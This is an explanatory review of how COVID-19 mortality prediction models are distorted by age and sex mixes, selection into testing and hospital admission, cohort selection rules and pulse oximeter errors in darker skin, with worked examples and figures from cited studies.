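Suppose 2% of younger patients and 20% of older patients die at every hospital. The training hospital has equal numbers of both, so 11% of its patients die, and a model that ignores age predicts 11% on average. In a hospital where 90% of patients are older, 18.2% die, and the ratio of observed to expected deaths (O:E) is 1.65. Where 90% are younger, 3.8% die and the O:E is 0.35. The model overestimates risk for younger patients and underestimates it for older patients in all three hospitals, but these errors cancel out in the training hospital because the two groups are the same size.

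A model with the right risk for each age group would stay accurate in all three hospitals, because its average prediction would rise and fall with the age mix. A change in the age mix makes a model less accurate if the model leaves age out, uses age bands that are too broad, or gives age a weight that does not fit the new place. For example, a model with a single band for everyone over 80 gives an 81-year-old and a 95-year-old the same risk, although an extra 14 years of age roughly quadruples the risk among infected people.

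The right weight for age seems to vary between countries. In the data of Kartsonaki and colleagues, ten extra years multiplied the death rate by 1.15 in Italy (1.05 to 1.26). The highest estimate was 3.50 in Poland, but it is very imprecise (1.19 to 10.29). A model with the average weight of 1.49 would give an 80-year-old about five times the death rate of a 40-year-old. With the Italian figure, the ratio would be about 1.7. In Italy, such a model could therefore be right on average and still predict too many deaths among older patients and too few among younger ones.

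Differences in admission rules may explain part of this, but probably not all, because the gradient also varies among infected people in general. Rickards and Kilpatrick (2023), in *Age-specific SARS-CoV-2 infection fatality rates*, found that infected people under 65 died more often in New York City in spring 2020 than infected people of the same age in most of the other places they compared.

### Too few patients at one end of the age range

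For ages that are rare in the training data, a prediction depends mostly on the type of model. In a simple logistic regression, each extra year adds the same amount to the log odds, so the model extends a straight line beyond the ages it was fitted to. A line through the infection risks at 30 and 60 gives 15% at age 90, which is somewhat low but within the interval in the table. At age 7 it gives 0.006%, nearly three times the estimate. At the youngest ages, the line keeps falling towards birth while the real risk rises again.

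A decision tree has a different problem, which is that it gives everyone beyond its last age cut-off the same risk. If researchers trained a tree on people aged 30 to 60, it would give a 90-year-old the same risk as the oldest people in the training data, about 1%, which is 20 times too low. Both models could do well when tested on other people aged 30 to 60, so such a test would not reveal either problem.

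Even a large dataset can contain few deaths among younger people. *Comparison of methods for predicting COVID-19-related death in the general population* uses the records of almost 12 million adults in England. People under 50 make up 53% of these adults but account for only 193 of the 7,999 deaths. The weights in a model fitted to such data mainly reflect what distinguishes the older people who died.

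### Predictors whose meaning changes with age or sex

High blood pressure is a clear example. Williamson, Walker and colleagues (2020), in *OpenSAFELY*, studied 17.3 million adults in England, of whom 10,926 died of COVID-19. They calculated hazard ratios, which here compare the death rates of people with and without high blood pressure after adjusting for other characteristics. For all ages together the ratio was 0.89, so high blood pressure seemed to go with a slightly lower risk. Separate estimates by age look very different:

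| Age | Hazard ratio for high blood pressure | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 3.10 | 1.69–5.70 |
| 40–49 | 2.73 | 1.96–3.81 |
| 50–59 | 2.07 | 1.73–2.47 |
| 60–69 | 1.32 | 1.17–1.50 |
| 70–79 | 0.94 | 0.86–1.02 |
| 80 and over | 0.73 | 0.69–0.78 |

If a model gave high blood pressure the same weight at every age, that weight would be close to the overall figure, because most of the deaths are among old people. The model would then lower the predicted risk of a 35-year-old with high blood pressure by about a tenth, when it should roughly triple it. Williamson and colleagues do not know why the association reverses, and they warn against interpreting their estimates as causal. A model can use a predictor without a causal explanation, but if the reversal comes from how English doctors treat or record high blood pressure, it may not hold elsewhere.

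Researchers can allow for such a change by adding an interaction term, which is the product of two predictors:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b_1 \times \text{age} + b_2 H + b_3 (\text{age} \times H)$$

H is 1 for a patient with high blood pressure and 0 for anyone else. High blood pressure adds b₂ + b₃ × age to the log odds, which can be positive at 35 and negative at 85. Without the last term, it adds b₂ at every age. A decision tree can learn the same pattern by splitting first on age and then on blood pressure, but only if the data contain enough young people who died.

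Similar reversals may occur between the sexes. Molani, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Risk factors for severe COVID-19 differ by age*, studied hospital patients in the western United States. Among those under 50, severely ill men had slightly more haemoglobin than other men (15.0 against 14.6 g/dL), while severely ill women had slightly less than other women (12.4 against 12.7). A model that gives haemoglobin the same weight for men and women can't fit both patterns. However, the differences are small, and the study compared so many blood values that a few will differ by chance.

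### How a pooled AUC can hide a useless score

In a hypothetical group of 2,000 patients, 20 of the 1,000 younger patients die, as do 200 of the 1,000 older patients. A score based only on age group gives every younger patient a risk of 2% and every older patient a risk of 20%. Pairing each of the 220 patients who died with each of the 1,780 who survived makes 391,600 pairs.

- In 196,000 pairs (200 × 980), an older patient died and a younger one survived, so the score has them in the right order.
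- In 16,000 pairs (20 × 800), a younger patient died and an older one survived, so the order is wrong.
- In the remaining 179,600 pairs, both patients are in the same age group and have the same score. Ties count as half.

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{196{,}000 + 0.5 \times 179{,}600}{391{,}600} \approx 0.73$$

That is not far below the 4C score's 0.77 in its later British patients. But within each age group everyone gets the same predicted risk, so the AUC is 0.5, no better than chance. In a hospital that treats only older people, every patient would get a risk of 20%, and the score could not help doctors decide whom to watch most closely. Checking calibration in each age group would not reveal the problem, because 2% and 20% are the correct average risks for their groups.

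Real models also discriminate less well within an age group, but they lose less because they use more than age. One of the English models in *Comparison of methods for predicting COVID-19-related death in the general population* had a C statistic of 0.92 in its first test period. Among people aged 80 and over, it was 0.77 for women and 0.65 for men. The gap between the sexes may be mostly chance, since only 455 people of all ages died in that period, and in two later periods the figures for both sexes were between 0.73 and 0.75. The overall C statistic was above 0.9 in all three periods.

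### Older models on later patients

Castro, McCoy and Perlis (2021), in *Assessment of the Performance Consistency of an Adverse Outcome Prediction Tool*, give an example from hospital patients. During the first wave, the team built two models at six Massachusetts hospitals, one to predict death and one to predict severe illness (intensive care, ventilation or death). Both used Lasso regression, which shrinks the predictors' weights and sets many to zero, leaving only the more useful predictors. The team then applied the models unchanged to 2,892 patients admitted between June 2020 and January 2021. The table also gives the share of severe cases whose predicted risk was above a fixed cut-off, the level that had marked the riskiest fifth of the training patients.

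| Later patients | Severe cases | AUC, severe illness | Severe cases flagged | Deaths | AUC, death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (2,892) | 241 | 0.78 (0.75–0.81) | 56% | 167 | 0.83 (0.80–0.87) |
| Under 50 (698) | 17 | 0.64 (0.48–0.79) | 18% | 7 | 0.56 (0.31–0.80) |
| 50–69 (954) | 58 | 0.69 (0.62–0.76) | 38% | 27 | 0.70 (0.60–0.80) |
| 70 and over (1,240) | 166 | 0.77 (0.73–0.80) | 66% | 133 | 0.81 (0.78–0.85) |
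| Women (1,460) | 91 | 0.77 (0.72–0.82) | 48% | 60 | 0.82 (0.76–0.88) |
| Men (1,432) | 150 | 0.78 (0.74–0.81) | 61% | 107 | 0.83 (0.79–0.87) |

For both outcomes, the AUC is higher for all patients together than for any single age band. The models did worst in patients under 50, but that group had only 17 severe cases and 7 deaths, so the intervals run from below chance to quite good. None of the 118 patients under 50 in the team's original test had died, so the team could not have measured how well the mortality model worked for that age group.

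The evidence is firmer for patients aged 50 to 69. In the original test, this group had the highest AUC for severe illness of the three age bands, at 0.83 (0.77 to 0.89). Its AUC then fell to 0.69, and the two intervals do not overlap. Over the same period, the AUC for all patients fell only from 0.81 to 0.78, a drop small enough that few hospitals would have worried about it.

The models ranked patients by risk about as well among women as among men, but the cut-off flagged 61% of severe cases among men and 48% among women. Fewer women passed the cut-off because their predicted risks were lower. Flagged women became severely ill about as often as flagged men (23% and 26%), so the gap in sensitivity does not mean that the models underestimated women's risk. The gap is also barely larger than chance could produce.

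### Models trained on one sex

In *Gender Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, Chung, Park and colleagues (2021) tested how a model trained on one sex performs on the other. They had data on 5,601 South Koreans with confirmed COVID-19 up to April 2020. They defined a severe case as one involving invasive ventilation, multiple organ failure or death, and 144 of the 2,310 men and 127 of the 3,291 women had severe cases. The team set aside a fifth of the patients for testing and trained three neural networks on the rest: one on men, one on women and one on both.

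| Trained on | Severe cases in training | Severe women caught (of 30) | False alarms, women (of 629) | Severe men caught (of 28) | False alarms, men (of 434) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sexes | 213 | 29 | 24 | 26 | 27 |
| Women | 97 | 28 | 42 | 24 | 59 |
| Men | 116 | 27 | 59 | 26 | 33 |

(The study's abstract has the results for men and women the wrong way round.)

The numbers of severe cases caught differ by only one or two patients. Chung and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but a standard formula puts the sensitivity between 74% and 97% for 27 of 30 cases caught, and between 83% and 99% for 29 of 30. The false alarms are stronger evidence of a difference. Among women, the model trained on men raised 59, compared with 24 for the model trained on both sexes. A lower cut-off cannot explain the extra false alarms, because it would also have caught more severe cases, and the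 model trained on men caught fewer.

The one-sex models had about half as many severe cases to learn from as the mixed model, which alone seems to have hurt them. Even on women, the model trained on women raised 42 false alarms and caught one fewer severe case than the mixed model. Chung and colleagues attribute the weaker results mainly to overfitting on small samples. But the sex of the training patients probably matters too, since for both men and women, the model trained on the same sex did better than the one trained on the other. Training the mixed model on only about 100 severe cases, half of them women, would better separate the two effects.

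### Do separate models help?

The Korean results support including both sexes in the training data, but count against training separate models when there are only about 100 severe cases of each sex. Molani and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about splitting by age. They used data from 51 hospitals in the second half of 2021, when the delta variant was dominant, to train gradient-boosted trees to predict ventilation or death within seven days. They trained separate models for patients aged 18 to 49 and for those aged 50 and over.

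| Model | Patients | Severe cases | AUC | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–49 | 1,963 | 153 | 0.80 (0.70–0.89) | 68% (51–84%) |
| Ages 50 and over | 4,943 | 595 | 0.83 (0.79–0.88) | 77% (69–85%) |
| All ages | 6,906 | 748 | 0.78 (0.73–0.82) | 71% (64–78%) |

Molani and colleagues conclude that both separate models beat the all-age model. But the intervals overlap, and the test set for the younger model had only about 31 severe cases. The three AUCs are also not directly comparable, because the models were tested on different patients. When the team predicted death alone, the all-age model scored highest, with 0.85 compared with 0.76 for younger patients and 0.80 for older ones. The study does not report running the all-age and younger models on the same young patients, which would be needed to show whether a separate model works better for them.

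Some evidence supports using different weights for different age groups. Body mass index was an important predictor in the younger group but not in the older one, where blood tests mattered more. But estimating the weights separately makes them less precise, because each model has fewer severe cases to learn from. A weight's uncertainty shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of severe cases, so going from 748 cases to 153 makes it about 2.2 times as large. After setting aside the test patients, the younger model had about 122 severe cases for 64 candidate predictors, fewer than two each. Splitting by sex usually reduces precision less than splitting by age, because both sexes have plenty of severe cases.

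Separate models make more sense with very large datasets, such as the general-population records used to build the Qcovid models for men and women. Even then, estimates for young adults can still be imprecise. For example, the interval for high blood pressure in people under 40 is wide, although it comes from data on 17 million people.

Most hospital studies have only a few hundred severe cases, so a shared model with age, sex and a few interaction terms chosen in advance is probably the better option. It uses data from every patient to estimate the weights that are similar across groups, and adds extra weights only where earlier research gives reason to expect a difference. Other methods fit the group models jointly, so that data from a larger group can improve the estimates for a smaller one. Whichever method a hospital chooses, it needs enough severe cases in each age band to test the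 result, and the 17 among younger patients in Massachusetts were too few.

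## Who is missing from the data because of poverty or poor access to care?

Almost every patient's record includes age and sex, but poverty and poor access to care are harder to find there, partly because they help determine who has a record at all. An infected person enters a training set only after getting a test, reaching a hospital, getting a bed and meeting the researchers' inclusion rules. Some people drop out at each step, and they are often more or less ill than those who remain.

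### Getting a test

Tests were scarce in early 2020. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) reports that several countries offered them mainly to people ill enough to need medical attention, as Britain did until the end of April. Most people with mild illness therefore never became confirmed cases. Those least likely to be confirmed were probably people who lived far from medical services, did not know which symptoms to look for, faced a language barrier or had nobody to take over their caring duties.

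If members of a group get tested only when they are very ill, a larger share of the group's confirmed cases will die than in other groups, even if the infection is equally dangerous for everyone. A model trained on confirmed cases then learns that belonging to this group raises the risk of death.

Griffith and colleagues looked for such selection in UK Biobank, a research project that follows British volunteers. Only 1,410 of the 486,967 participants had data on a COVID-19 test. The team found that 811 of 2,556 characteristics (32%) were associated with having had a test, including socio-economic status, frailty, air pollution and medication. One of the strongest associations was with a genetic marker of ancestry, and participants from ethnic minorities were less likely to have had a test. The volunteers were not a random sample of the British population, so selection among the general public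 may differ.

Comparing hospital admission rates gives a rough idea of how many mild cases are missing from the data. According to *Application of information from external data to correct for collider bias*, only about the most severe 15% of COVID-19 cases need hospital care. In *Association of Race and Ethnicity With Comorbidities and Survival* (Kabarriti, Brodin and colleagues, 2020), 55% of the 5,902 people who tested positive at Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx in spring 2020 were admitted. Among everyone tested there, 69% of Black patients and 53% of White patients were positive. The difference could mean that infection was more common among Black residents, or that they had to be more obviously ill to get a test.

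### Getting a bed

Not everyone who tests positive is admitted to hospital. Drukker and colleagues note that some socio-economic groups may have sought care later than others, when their illness was more advanced. Griffith and colleagues note that frail people in care homes may stay there with symptoms for which a younger person would go to hospital. Admission also depends on how many beds are free.

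Suppose two districts each have 200 moderate patients, of whom 5% die, and 50 severe patients, of whom 40% die. District A has enough beds for everyone. District B is poorer and admits only the severe patients. For simplicity, assume moderate patients are as likely to die at home as in hospital.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Infected people | 250 | 250 |
| Deaths among them | 30 (12%) | 30 (12%) |
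| Inpatients | 250 | 50 |
| Deaths among inpatients | 30 (12%) | 20 (40%) |
| Deaths at home | 0 | 10 |

The disease is the same in both districts, but the death rate in District B's hospital is more than three times that in District A's. A model trained in District A without data on how ill each patient is predicts a 12% risk for everyone. It predicts 6 deaths among the 50 inpatients in District B, where 20 die, so the O:E is 3.3. A model trained the same way in District B predicts a 40% risk for everyone. In District A, it predicts 100 deaths instead of 30, and its predicted risk for a moderate patient is eight times too high.

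Recording severity fixes the model from District A but not the one from District B. With severity recorded, the District A model can predict 40% for severe patients and 5% for the others, which is right in both places. The District B data include no moderate patients, so that model's predictions for them are guesses based on severe cases. More data from District B would not help as long as the hospital turns moderate cases away.

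Pooling the two hospitals' records can introduce a different error. If the pooled data include patients' district or income but not how ill they were, the model will assign people from District B a much higher risk of death. This is correct for District B's current inpatients, so testing the model on more of them would not reveal the problem. If the district then gets enough beds and admits everyone, the model will predict 100 deaths there, but only 30 will occur.

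### How selection creates and hides links

In the pooled data, district and death are linked among inpatients although they are unrelated among infected people. Griffith and colleagues call this collider bias. A collider is a variable that two other variables influence. Here the collider is admission, which depends on district and severity of illness. District and severity are therefore linked among admitted patients, because a patient from District B had to be severely ill to be admitted.

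The size of the distortion depends on four admission rates. The odds ratio compares the odds of death in District B with those in District A, and s is the share of a group that the hospital admits:

$$\text{OR}_{\text{inpatients}} = \text{OR}_{\text{all infected}} \times \frac{s_{\text{B, died}} \times s_{\text{A, survived}}}{s_{\text{B, survived}} \times s_{\text{A, died}}}$$

District A admits everyone, so its admission rates for people who die and people who survive are both 1. District B admits 20 of the 30 people who die (67%) and 30 of the 220 who survive (14%). The true odds ratio is 1, and the inpatient odds ratio is 0.667 / 0.136, or 4.9. Griffith and colleagues give the same formula for the case where the true odds ratio is 1.

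Selection can also make a risk factor look protective. Griffith and colleagues describe a simplified version of early testing in Britain, in which only frontline health workers and people ill enough for hospital get a test. Suppose 15% of infected health workers become severely ill, compared with 10% of other infected people. Among those who test positive, only 15% of the health workers are severely ill, but everyone else is, because other people are tested only if they are ill enough for hospital. Health work therefore seems to protect against severe illness in these data, even though it raises the risk.

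Such effects can arise without extreme selection rules. An early study found surprisingly few smokers among COVID-19 patients, and Griffith and colleagues tested whether selection alone could produce such a result. They assumed that smokers made up 27% of the population and 5% of the sample, and that smoking had no effect on infection. They varied how strongly infection affected a person's chance of being sampled. In 40% of the combinations they tried, smoking appeared to at least double or halve the odds of infection.

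Estimates can also change with the sample. In an early batch of data from a British symptom-tracking app, people taking ACE inhibitors, a type of blood-pressure drug, had more than four times the odds of reporting a probable infection. In a later and larger batch, they had about twice the odds, and among app users who had been tested, the drugs seemed slightly protective.

Links of this kind invalidate a study of causes, but a prediction model can sometimes use them. Griffith and colleagues give the example of a model trained in London to predict whether a test will be positive, which should work well in the north-east of England if people there get tested for the same reasons. Likewise, a hospital model does not have to be accurate for people who stay at home. It fails when it is used in a hospital that admits different kinds of patients, or when someone uses it to decide who should be admitted.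 Differences in admission rules may therefore explain part of the large variation in death rates between the hospitals in the meta-analysis by de Jong and colleagues.

Researchers can partly correct for selection by weighting. If a hospital admits one in four moderate patients, each admitted patient counts four times in training, to also represent the three who stayed at home. Calculating these weights requires data on people outside the sample, which hospital records alone cannot provide. Weighting also requires that everyone had some chance of admission. Moderate patients in District B had none, so the sample includes none of them to weight.

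### Why race did not predict death at Montefiore

Ikemura and colleagues included race in their models for predicting death among Montefiore inpatients. To their surprise, it was not an important predictor, although Black Americans were dying of COVID-19 at a higher rate than White Americans. They point out that beds were scarce and that only people with severe symptoms got one. They also cite *The association of race and COVID-19 mortality* (2020), which started from 505,992 people who had used Montefiore's outpatient services and found no considerable difference in death rates between hospitalized Black and White patients.

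Kabarriti and colleagues studied everyone who tested positive at Montefiore between mid-March and mid-April 2020. Their figures show how admission affected the data. The last two rows are calculated from their counts.

| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a positive test | 509 | 1,935 | 1,905 |
| Died | 20.0% | 17.2% | 16.2% |
| Became inpatients | 48% | 62% | 60% |
| Died, inpatients only | 40.3% | 26.8% | 25.4% |
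| Inpatients among those who died | 96% | 97% | 94% |
| Inpatients among those who survived | 36% | 55% | 54% |

Among all patients who tested positive, death rates differed by race no more than chance could explain, and the odds of death for White patients were 1.2 times those for Black patients. Among inpatients, White patients died far more often, with odds 1.8 times those for Black patients. Nearly everyone who died had been an inpatient, whatever their race, but many more Black and Hispanic survivors than White survivors had spent time in hospital, which lowered the inpatient death rates of those two groups.

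The hospital may have admitted Black patients with milder illness, or Black patients may have survived more often when equally ill. Age also plays a part, because 19% of the White patients were over 80, compared with 11% of the Black patients. After adjusting for age, sex, other illnesses and neighbourhood wealth, Kabarriti and colleagues still found that the death rate among Black patients with a positive test was 0.69 times the White rate (0.55 to 0.87).

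In Montefiore Einstein's *Study Finds No Racial Disparity in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates at Montefiore* (2020), Andrew Racine, one of the researchers, said that the influence of race and ethnicity "stopped at the hospital door". His remark fits the finding that Black and Hispanic patients did not do worse after a positive test, but it leaves out what happened before patients reached the hospital, when much of the difference in population death rates seems to arise.

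In Louisiana, Black people made up 31% of the patients of one health system, but 77% of those hospitalised with COVID-19 and 71% of those who died, according to the NHS's summary of *Hospitalization and Mortality among Black Patients and White Patients with Covid-19*. They were therefore roughly seven times as likely as White people to be hospitalised with COVID-19 and five times as likely to die of it. Among people already in hospital, however, Black patients had no higher risk of death than White patients after adjustment for social and clinical differences. A model trained on these inpatients could correctly give race no weight, but its predictions would not show the fivefold difference in death rates outside the hospital data.

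In some places, higher rates of confirmed cases explain only part of the gap in deaths between Black and White people. *Understanding contributors to racial and ethnic inequities in COVID-19 incidence and mortality* reports that by September 2020, Missouri had recorded 58.3 deaths per 100,000 Black residents and 19.4 per 100,000 White residents, a ratio of 3.0, compared with 1.9 for confirmed cases. Deaths per confirmed case were therefore about 1.6 times as high among Black residents, before any adjustment for age or illness. Black residents may have been more likely to die once infected, or less likely to get a test when mildly ill. Kabarriti and colleagues raise the second possibility to explain why other places reported higher death rates among Black patients than Montefiore did.

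Most other hospital studies agree with the Montefiore findings. *Association of Race With Mortality Among Patients Hospitalized With Coronavirus Disease 2019* (Yehia, Winegar and colleagues, 2020) found no difference in mortality between Black and White inpatients at 92 US hospitals after adjustment. *Assessment of Racial/Ethnic Disparities in Hospitalization and Mortality in Patients With COVID-19* (Ogedegbe, Ravenell and colleagues, 2020) found that Black inpatients at another New York health system were less likely than White ones to die or go to a hospice. In *The impact of race and ethnicity on outcomes in 19,584 adults hospitalized*, unadjusted mortality was slightly higher among Black inpatients than White ones (22.7% and 20.8%). A review of North American research, *The Impact of Comorbidities among Ethnic Minorities on COVID-19 Severity and Mortality*, found a link between race and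 death in 40 of 52 studies, though the studies did not all compare the same groups.

The finding by Ikemura and colleagues is also weaker evidence than it looks. A variable can rank low in importance because other variables carry the same information, and the models had data on kidney function, diabetes and heart disease, which differ between the groups. Only 428 patients were recorded as White, and about half of all patients had their race recorded as "other" or unknown. Low importance also does not mean that the models worked equally well for each group. Checking that would require separate results for Black and White patients.

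### Care in another hospital

Some patients get all the care they need but appear in the data not to have had it. *Predicting clinical outcomes of SARS-CoV-2 infection during the Omicron wave* (Cogill, Nallamshetty and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained on data from 172,814 US veterans who tested positive between January and August 2022. The data came from the Veterans Health Administration (VA), which runs its own hospitals. Its COVID-19 database includes every death, wherever it happened, but not hospital stays outside the VA.

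Having other health insurance was one of the strongest predictors of a lower risk of hospitalisation. Cogill and colleagues suggest that veterans with other insurance may have gone to hospitals outside the VA. Suppose 10% of veterans need a hospital stay whether or not they have other insurance, and those who have it go elsewhere four times out of ten. The VA will then record stays for only 6% of the veterans with other insurance. A model trained on VA records will predict 6% for this group, and the prediction will look accurate when tested on more VA records because the same stays are missing there too.

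An unknown blood type was another strong predictor of lower risk. Veterans who rarely use VA hospitals are probably less likely to have a blood type on file there, so the model may have been identifying people who get their care elsewhere.

A model trained only on VA inpatients would learn from fewer than half of the cohort's deaths. Of the 15,831 veterans with a recorded hospital stay, 7% (about 1,100) died within 30 days, while the whole cohort had 2,578 deaths. The others who died had no hospital stay on record. Some of them probably died in other hospitals, and others at home or in nursing homes. At Montefiore, by contrast, 95% of the recorded deaths were among inpatients.

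Cogill and colleagues avoided this problem for one outcome by predicting death among everyone who tested positive. That model ranked patients better than the one for hospitalisation, with an AUC of 0.90 compared with 0.82. The comparison does not measure the harm from missing hospital stays, because death may be easier to predict anyway.

### The researchers' own rules

Patients in a hospital's records can still drop out when researchers prepare the data. Only 120 of the 841 patients in Delhi had all the blood tests that the Wuhan rule needs. In *Understanding contributors to racial and ethnic inequities in COVID-19 incidence and mortality*, about 12% of Missouri's confirmed cases had no match in earlier hospital data. People without a match may be healthy, new to the state or unable to afford care.

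Haghighathoseini (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cohort Selection Criteria*, tested how much such rules matter. The data came from the National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C), which pools the electronic records of more than 70 US health care institutions. The aim was always to predict death in hospital among adults with COVID-19, but the study defined this group in many different ways. Four decisions with two options each gave 16 versions:

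- whether to identify COVID-19 cases by laboratory tests or by diagnosis codes
- whether to find hospital stays by searching the visit descriptions or by using N3C's own variable
- whether a positive test could date from up to 7 or up to 10 days before admission
- whether to drop stays without an exact time of admission

Two more decisions, whether to drop records with no care provider code and whether to drop those with no location code, raised the number of versions from 16 to 64. A researcher could defend any of these versions. The study trained three types of model on each version and tested them on every version, which makes 256 combinations per model type with 16 versions and 4,096 with 64. The table gives the lowest and highest AUC for two of the three types.

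| Test patients | Logistic regression, 16 versions | Gradient boosting, 16 versions | Logistic regression, 64 versions | Gradient boosting, 64 versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70–0.77 | 0.63–0.86 | 0.69–0.79 | 0.59–0.78 |
| Men | 0.70–0.74 | 0.65–0.75 | 0.68–0.78 | 0.59–0.90 |
| Women | 0.70–0.76 | 0.66–0.77 | 0.70–0.80 | 0.60–0.91 |
| Black | 0.68–0.74 | 0.63–0.75 | 0.69–0.78 | 0.61–0.90 |
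| White | 0.70–0.73 | 0.64–0.75 | 0.68–0.75 | 0.57–0.86 |
| Asian | 0.74–0.80 | 0.65–0.82 | 0.71–0.81 | 0.50–0.97 |
| Hispanic | 0.70–0.77 | 0.67–0.78 | 0.71–0.81 | 0.62–0.93 |
| Non-Hispanic | 0.70–0.74 | 0.64–0.75 | 0.68–0.77 | 0.59–0.88 |

The overall figures for gradient boosting probably contain an error. The 64 versions should include the original 16, so adding versions cannot lower the highest AUC from 0.86 to 0.78. An overall AUC of 0.86 also does not fit with a maximum of 0.75 for men and 0.77 for women.

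The ranges within each group are more plausible, but they mix several effects. The test patients change along with the training patients, so some of the variation comes from differences in case mix. Gradient boosting may also have been unstable because of its settings. Its learning rate, which controls how strongly each new tree corrects the earlier ones, was 0.5, about ten times as high as in an earlier study by the same researchers. Logistic regression varied much less, by 0.07 to 0.10 within each group across the 64 versions, but that is still as large as many reported improvements of one model over another.

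Among the first four decisions, the rule on admission times influenced the AUC most. When all six were considered, the rule on provider codes also had a large influence. As well as selecting patients, the admission-time rule changes the predictors, because the models use measurements from the first 48 hours in hospital, and without an exact admission time researchers have to count those hours from midnight.

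The earlier study, by Haghighathoseini, Wojtusiak and colleagues, in *Does Cohort Selection Affect Machine Learning from Clinical Data?*, shows who disappears. These are the numbers of patients in two versions that differ only in the admission-time rule:

| Group | All stays | Only stays with an exact time | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 303,418 | 124,985 | 59% |
| White | 191,356 | 73,539 | 62% |
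| Black | 55,018 | 22,081 | 60% |
| Asian | 8,714 | 4,729 | 46% |
| Native Hawaiian | 1,452 | 311 | 79% |
| Multiple races | 3,276 | 130 | 96% |
| Hispanic (any race) | 38,549 | 22,425 | 42% |

The rule does not use race, but it removes nearly all patients of multiple races and fewer than half of Hispanic patients. This is most likely because some hospitals do not supply exact times, and those hospitals serve different populations or record race differently. The rule also removes sicker patients. The death rate was 15.5% across all stays and 13.1% after applying the rule, which implies a rate of about 17% among the patients it removed.

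Models trained under the strict rule had an AUC of 0.75 or 0.76 on similar patients, depending on the model type, but only 0.68 to 0.70 on the patients the rule had removed. Models trained on all stays reached 0.73 or 0.74 on the removed patients, so the strict models did not do worse simply because those patients were harder to rank. The gap was larger among the removed Hispanic patients, for whom the strict models had an AUC of 0.59 to 0.68 and the broader models 0.73 or 0.74. On patients with exact times, the broader models had an AUC of 0.74, only 0.01 or 0.02 lower than the strict models.

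Hispanic ethnicity was among the most important predictors in the random forests trained on all stays, but not in those trained under the strict rule. A finding that race or ethnicity does not predict death, like the one at Montefiore, can therefore depend on a technical decision about timestamps.

Neither study shows how the rules affect poor patients, because neither breaks down its results by socio-economic status. The smallest ethnic groups had too few patients to measure the effect on them. Some versions in the 2026 study contained no Native Hawaiian or multiracial patients to train or test on, and the AUC of zero reported for these groups only means that data were missing. In the earlier study, the test set had 24 Native Hawaiian patients whom the strict rule had removed. The strict models' AUC for them was between 0.30 and 0.48, where guessing would give 0.5, but at the average death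 rate only about four of the 24 would have died, which is too few for a reliable AUC.

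## How does unequal care distort measurements and outcomes?

Even when a patient is in the data, the record may be wrong or incomplete. Some devices are less accurate for some groups, and hospitals differ in which tests they run and how they record the results. Care also affects the outcomes that models use as labels, since a patient can only go to intensive care if there is a bed.

### Oxygen readings and skin tone

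A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light (660 and 940 nanometres) through it. The device uses the amount of each wavelength absorbed to estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. The skin pigment melanin also absorbs light, and the devices tend to read too high in people with darker skin. A more accurate measurement requires blood from an artery. Occult hypoxaemia is when arterial saturation is below 88% but the oximeter reads about 92% or more.

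*Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* reports Sjoding and co-workers' finding that pulse oximeters missed low blood oxygen almost three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. Most later research agrees. In the review *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, 17 of the 18 studies of existing hospital records found errors related to ethnicity. The exception had only 194 patients, all with COVID-19.

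*Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* (Fawzy, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a much larger COVID-19 dataset of 24,504 patients at 186 US hospitals who had an oximeter reading within ten minutes of an arterial measurement.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,133 | 3,922 | 7,895 | 2,554 |
| Patients with occult hypoxaemia at least once | 13.0% | 18.3% | 20.9% | 19.7% |
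| Paired measurements with occult hypoxaemia | 3.5% | 4.9% | 5.1% | 4.5% |
| Extra over-reading compared with White patients, in percentage points | – | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The third row gives the fairer comparison because patients with more measurements had more chances of getting a misleading one. Hispanic patients had about ten measurement pairs each, compared with about seven for White patients.

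During the pandemic, patients at these hospitals were eligible for the drugs remdesivir and dexamethasone if their oxygen saturation was below 94%. Fawzy and colleagues studied 8,635 patients whose oximeter reading on arrival was at least 94% without extra oxygen. They counted a need for treatment as unrecognised if the first arterial value was below 94% while the oximeter still showed 94% or more. The odds of an unrecognised need were 1.46 times as high for Black patients as for White patients (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.72), and 1.18 times as high for Hispanic patients (1.01 to 1.39).

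Patients with an unrecognised need got one of the drugs after a median of 7.3 hours, compared with 6.5 hours when both measurements were low. They also had 2.41 times the odds of returning to hospital within 30 days (1.39 to 4.18), but no higher odds of dying in hospital (0.84, 0.71 to 1.01). The error could still have caused deaths, because patients whose oximeter reading was also low were probably sicker to begin with, which would hide any extra deaths in the other group. The study also included only patients who had an arterial test, which could reveal the error. It left out patients whose doctors trusted the oximeter and ordered no such test, and they may have waited much longer for treatment.

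### A small error near a cut-off

Most of these studies used race as a stand-in for skin tone. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) measured skin tone directly with a spectrophotometer. The study tested five models of oximeter that the National Health Service had given to COVID-19 patients in England for home use. Its 903 participants were on ventilators in intensive care, where arterial blood samples are routine.

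At the same arterial saturation, the devices read on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin. This small difference matters because the home scheme told patients to seek help at a reading of 94% or below. When arterial saturation was 92% or lower, the devices still read above 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of measurements for dark skin and 1.2% to 26.9% for light skin, depending on the device.

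A small systematic error can have a large effect. Suppose a patient's arterial saturation is 92% and the device's random error has a standard deviation of 2 points. With no systematic error, the reading is above 94% about 16% of the time. If the device also reads 1.5 points too high on average, this rises to about 40%.

All five devices read too low at high saturations, so the upward shift with darker skin brought some readings closer to the truth, and patients with darker skin had fewer false alarms. The errors may differ in size at home, because critically ill patients often have poor blood flow to the fingers, which makes the skin-tone error worse. The study did not test the oximeters that hospitals normally use.

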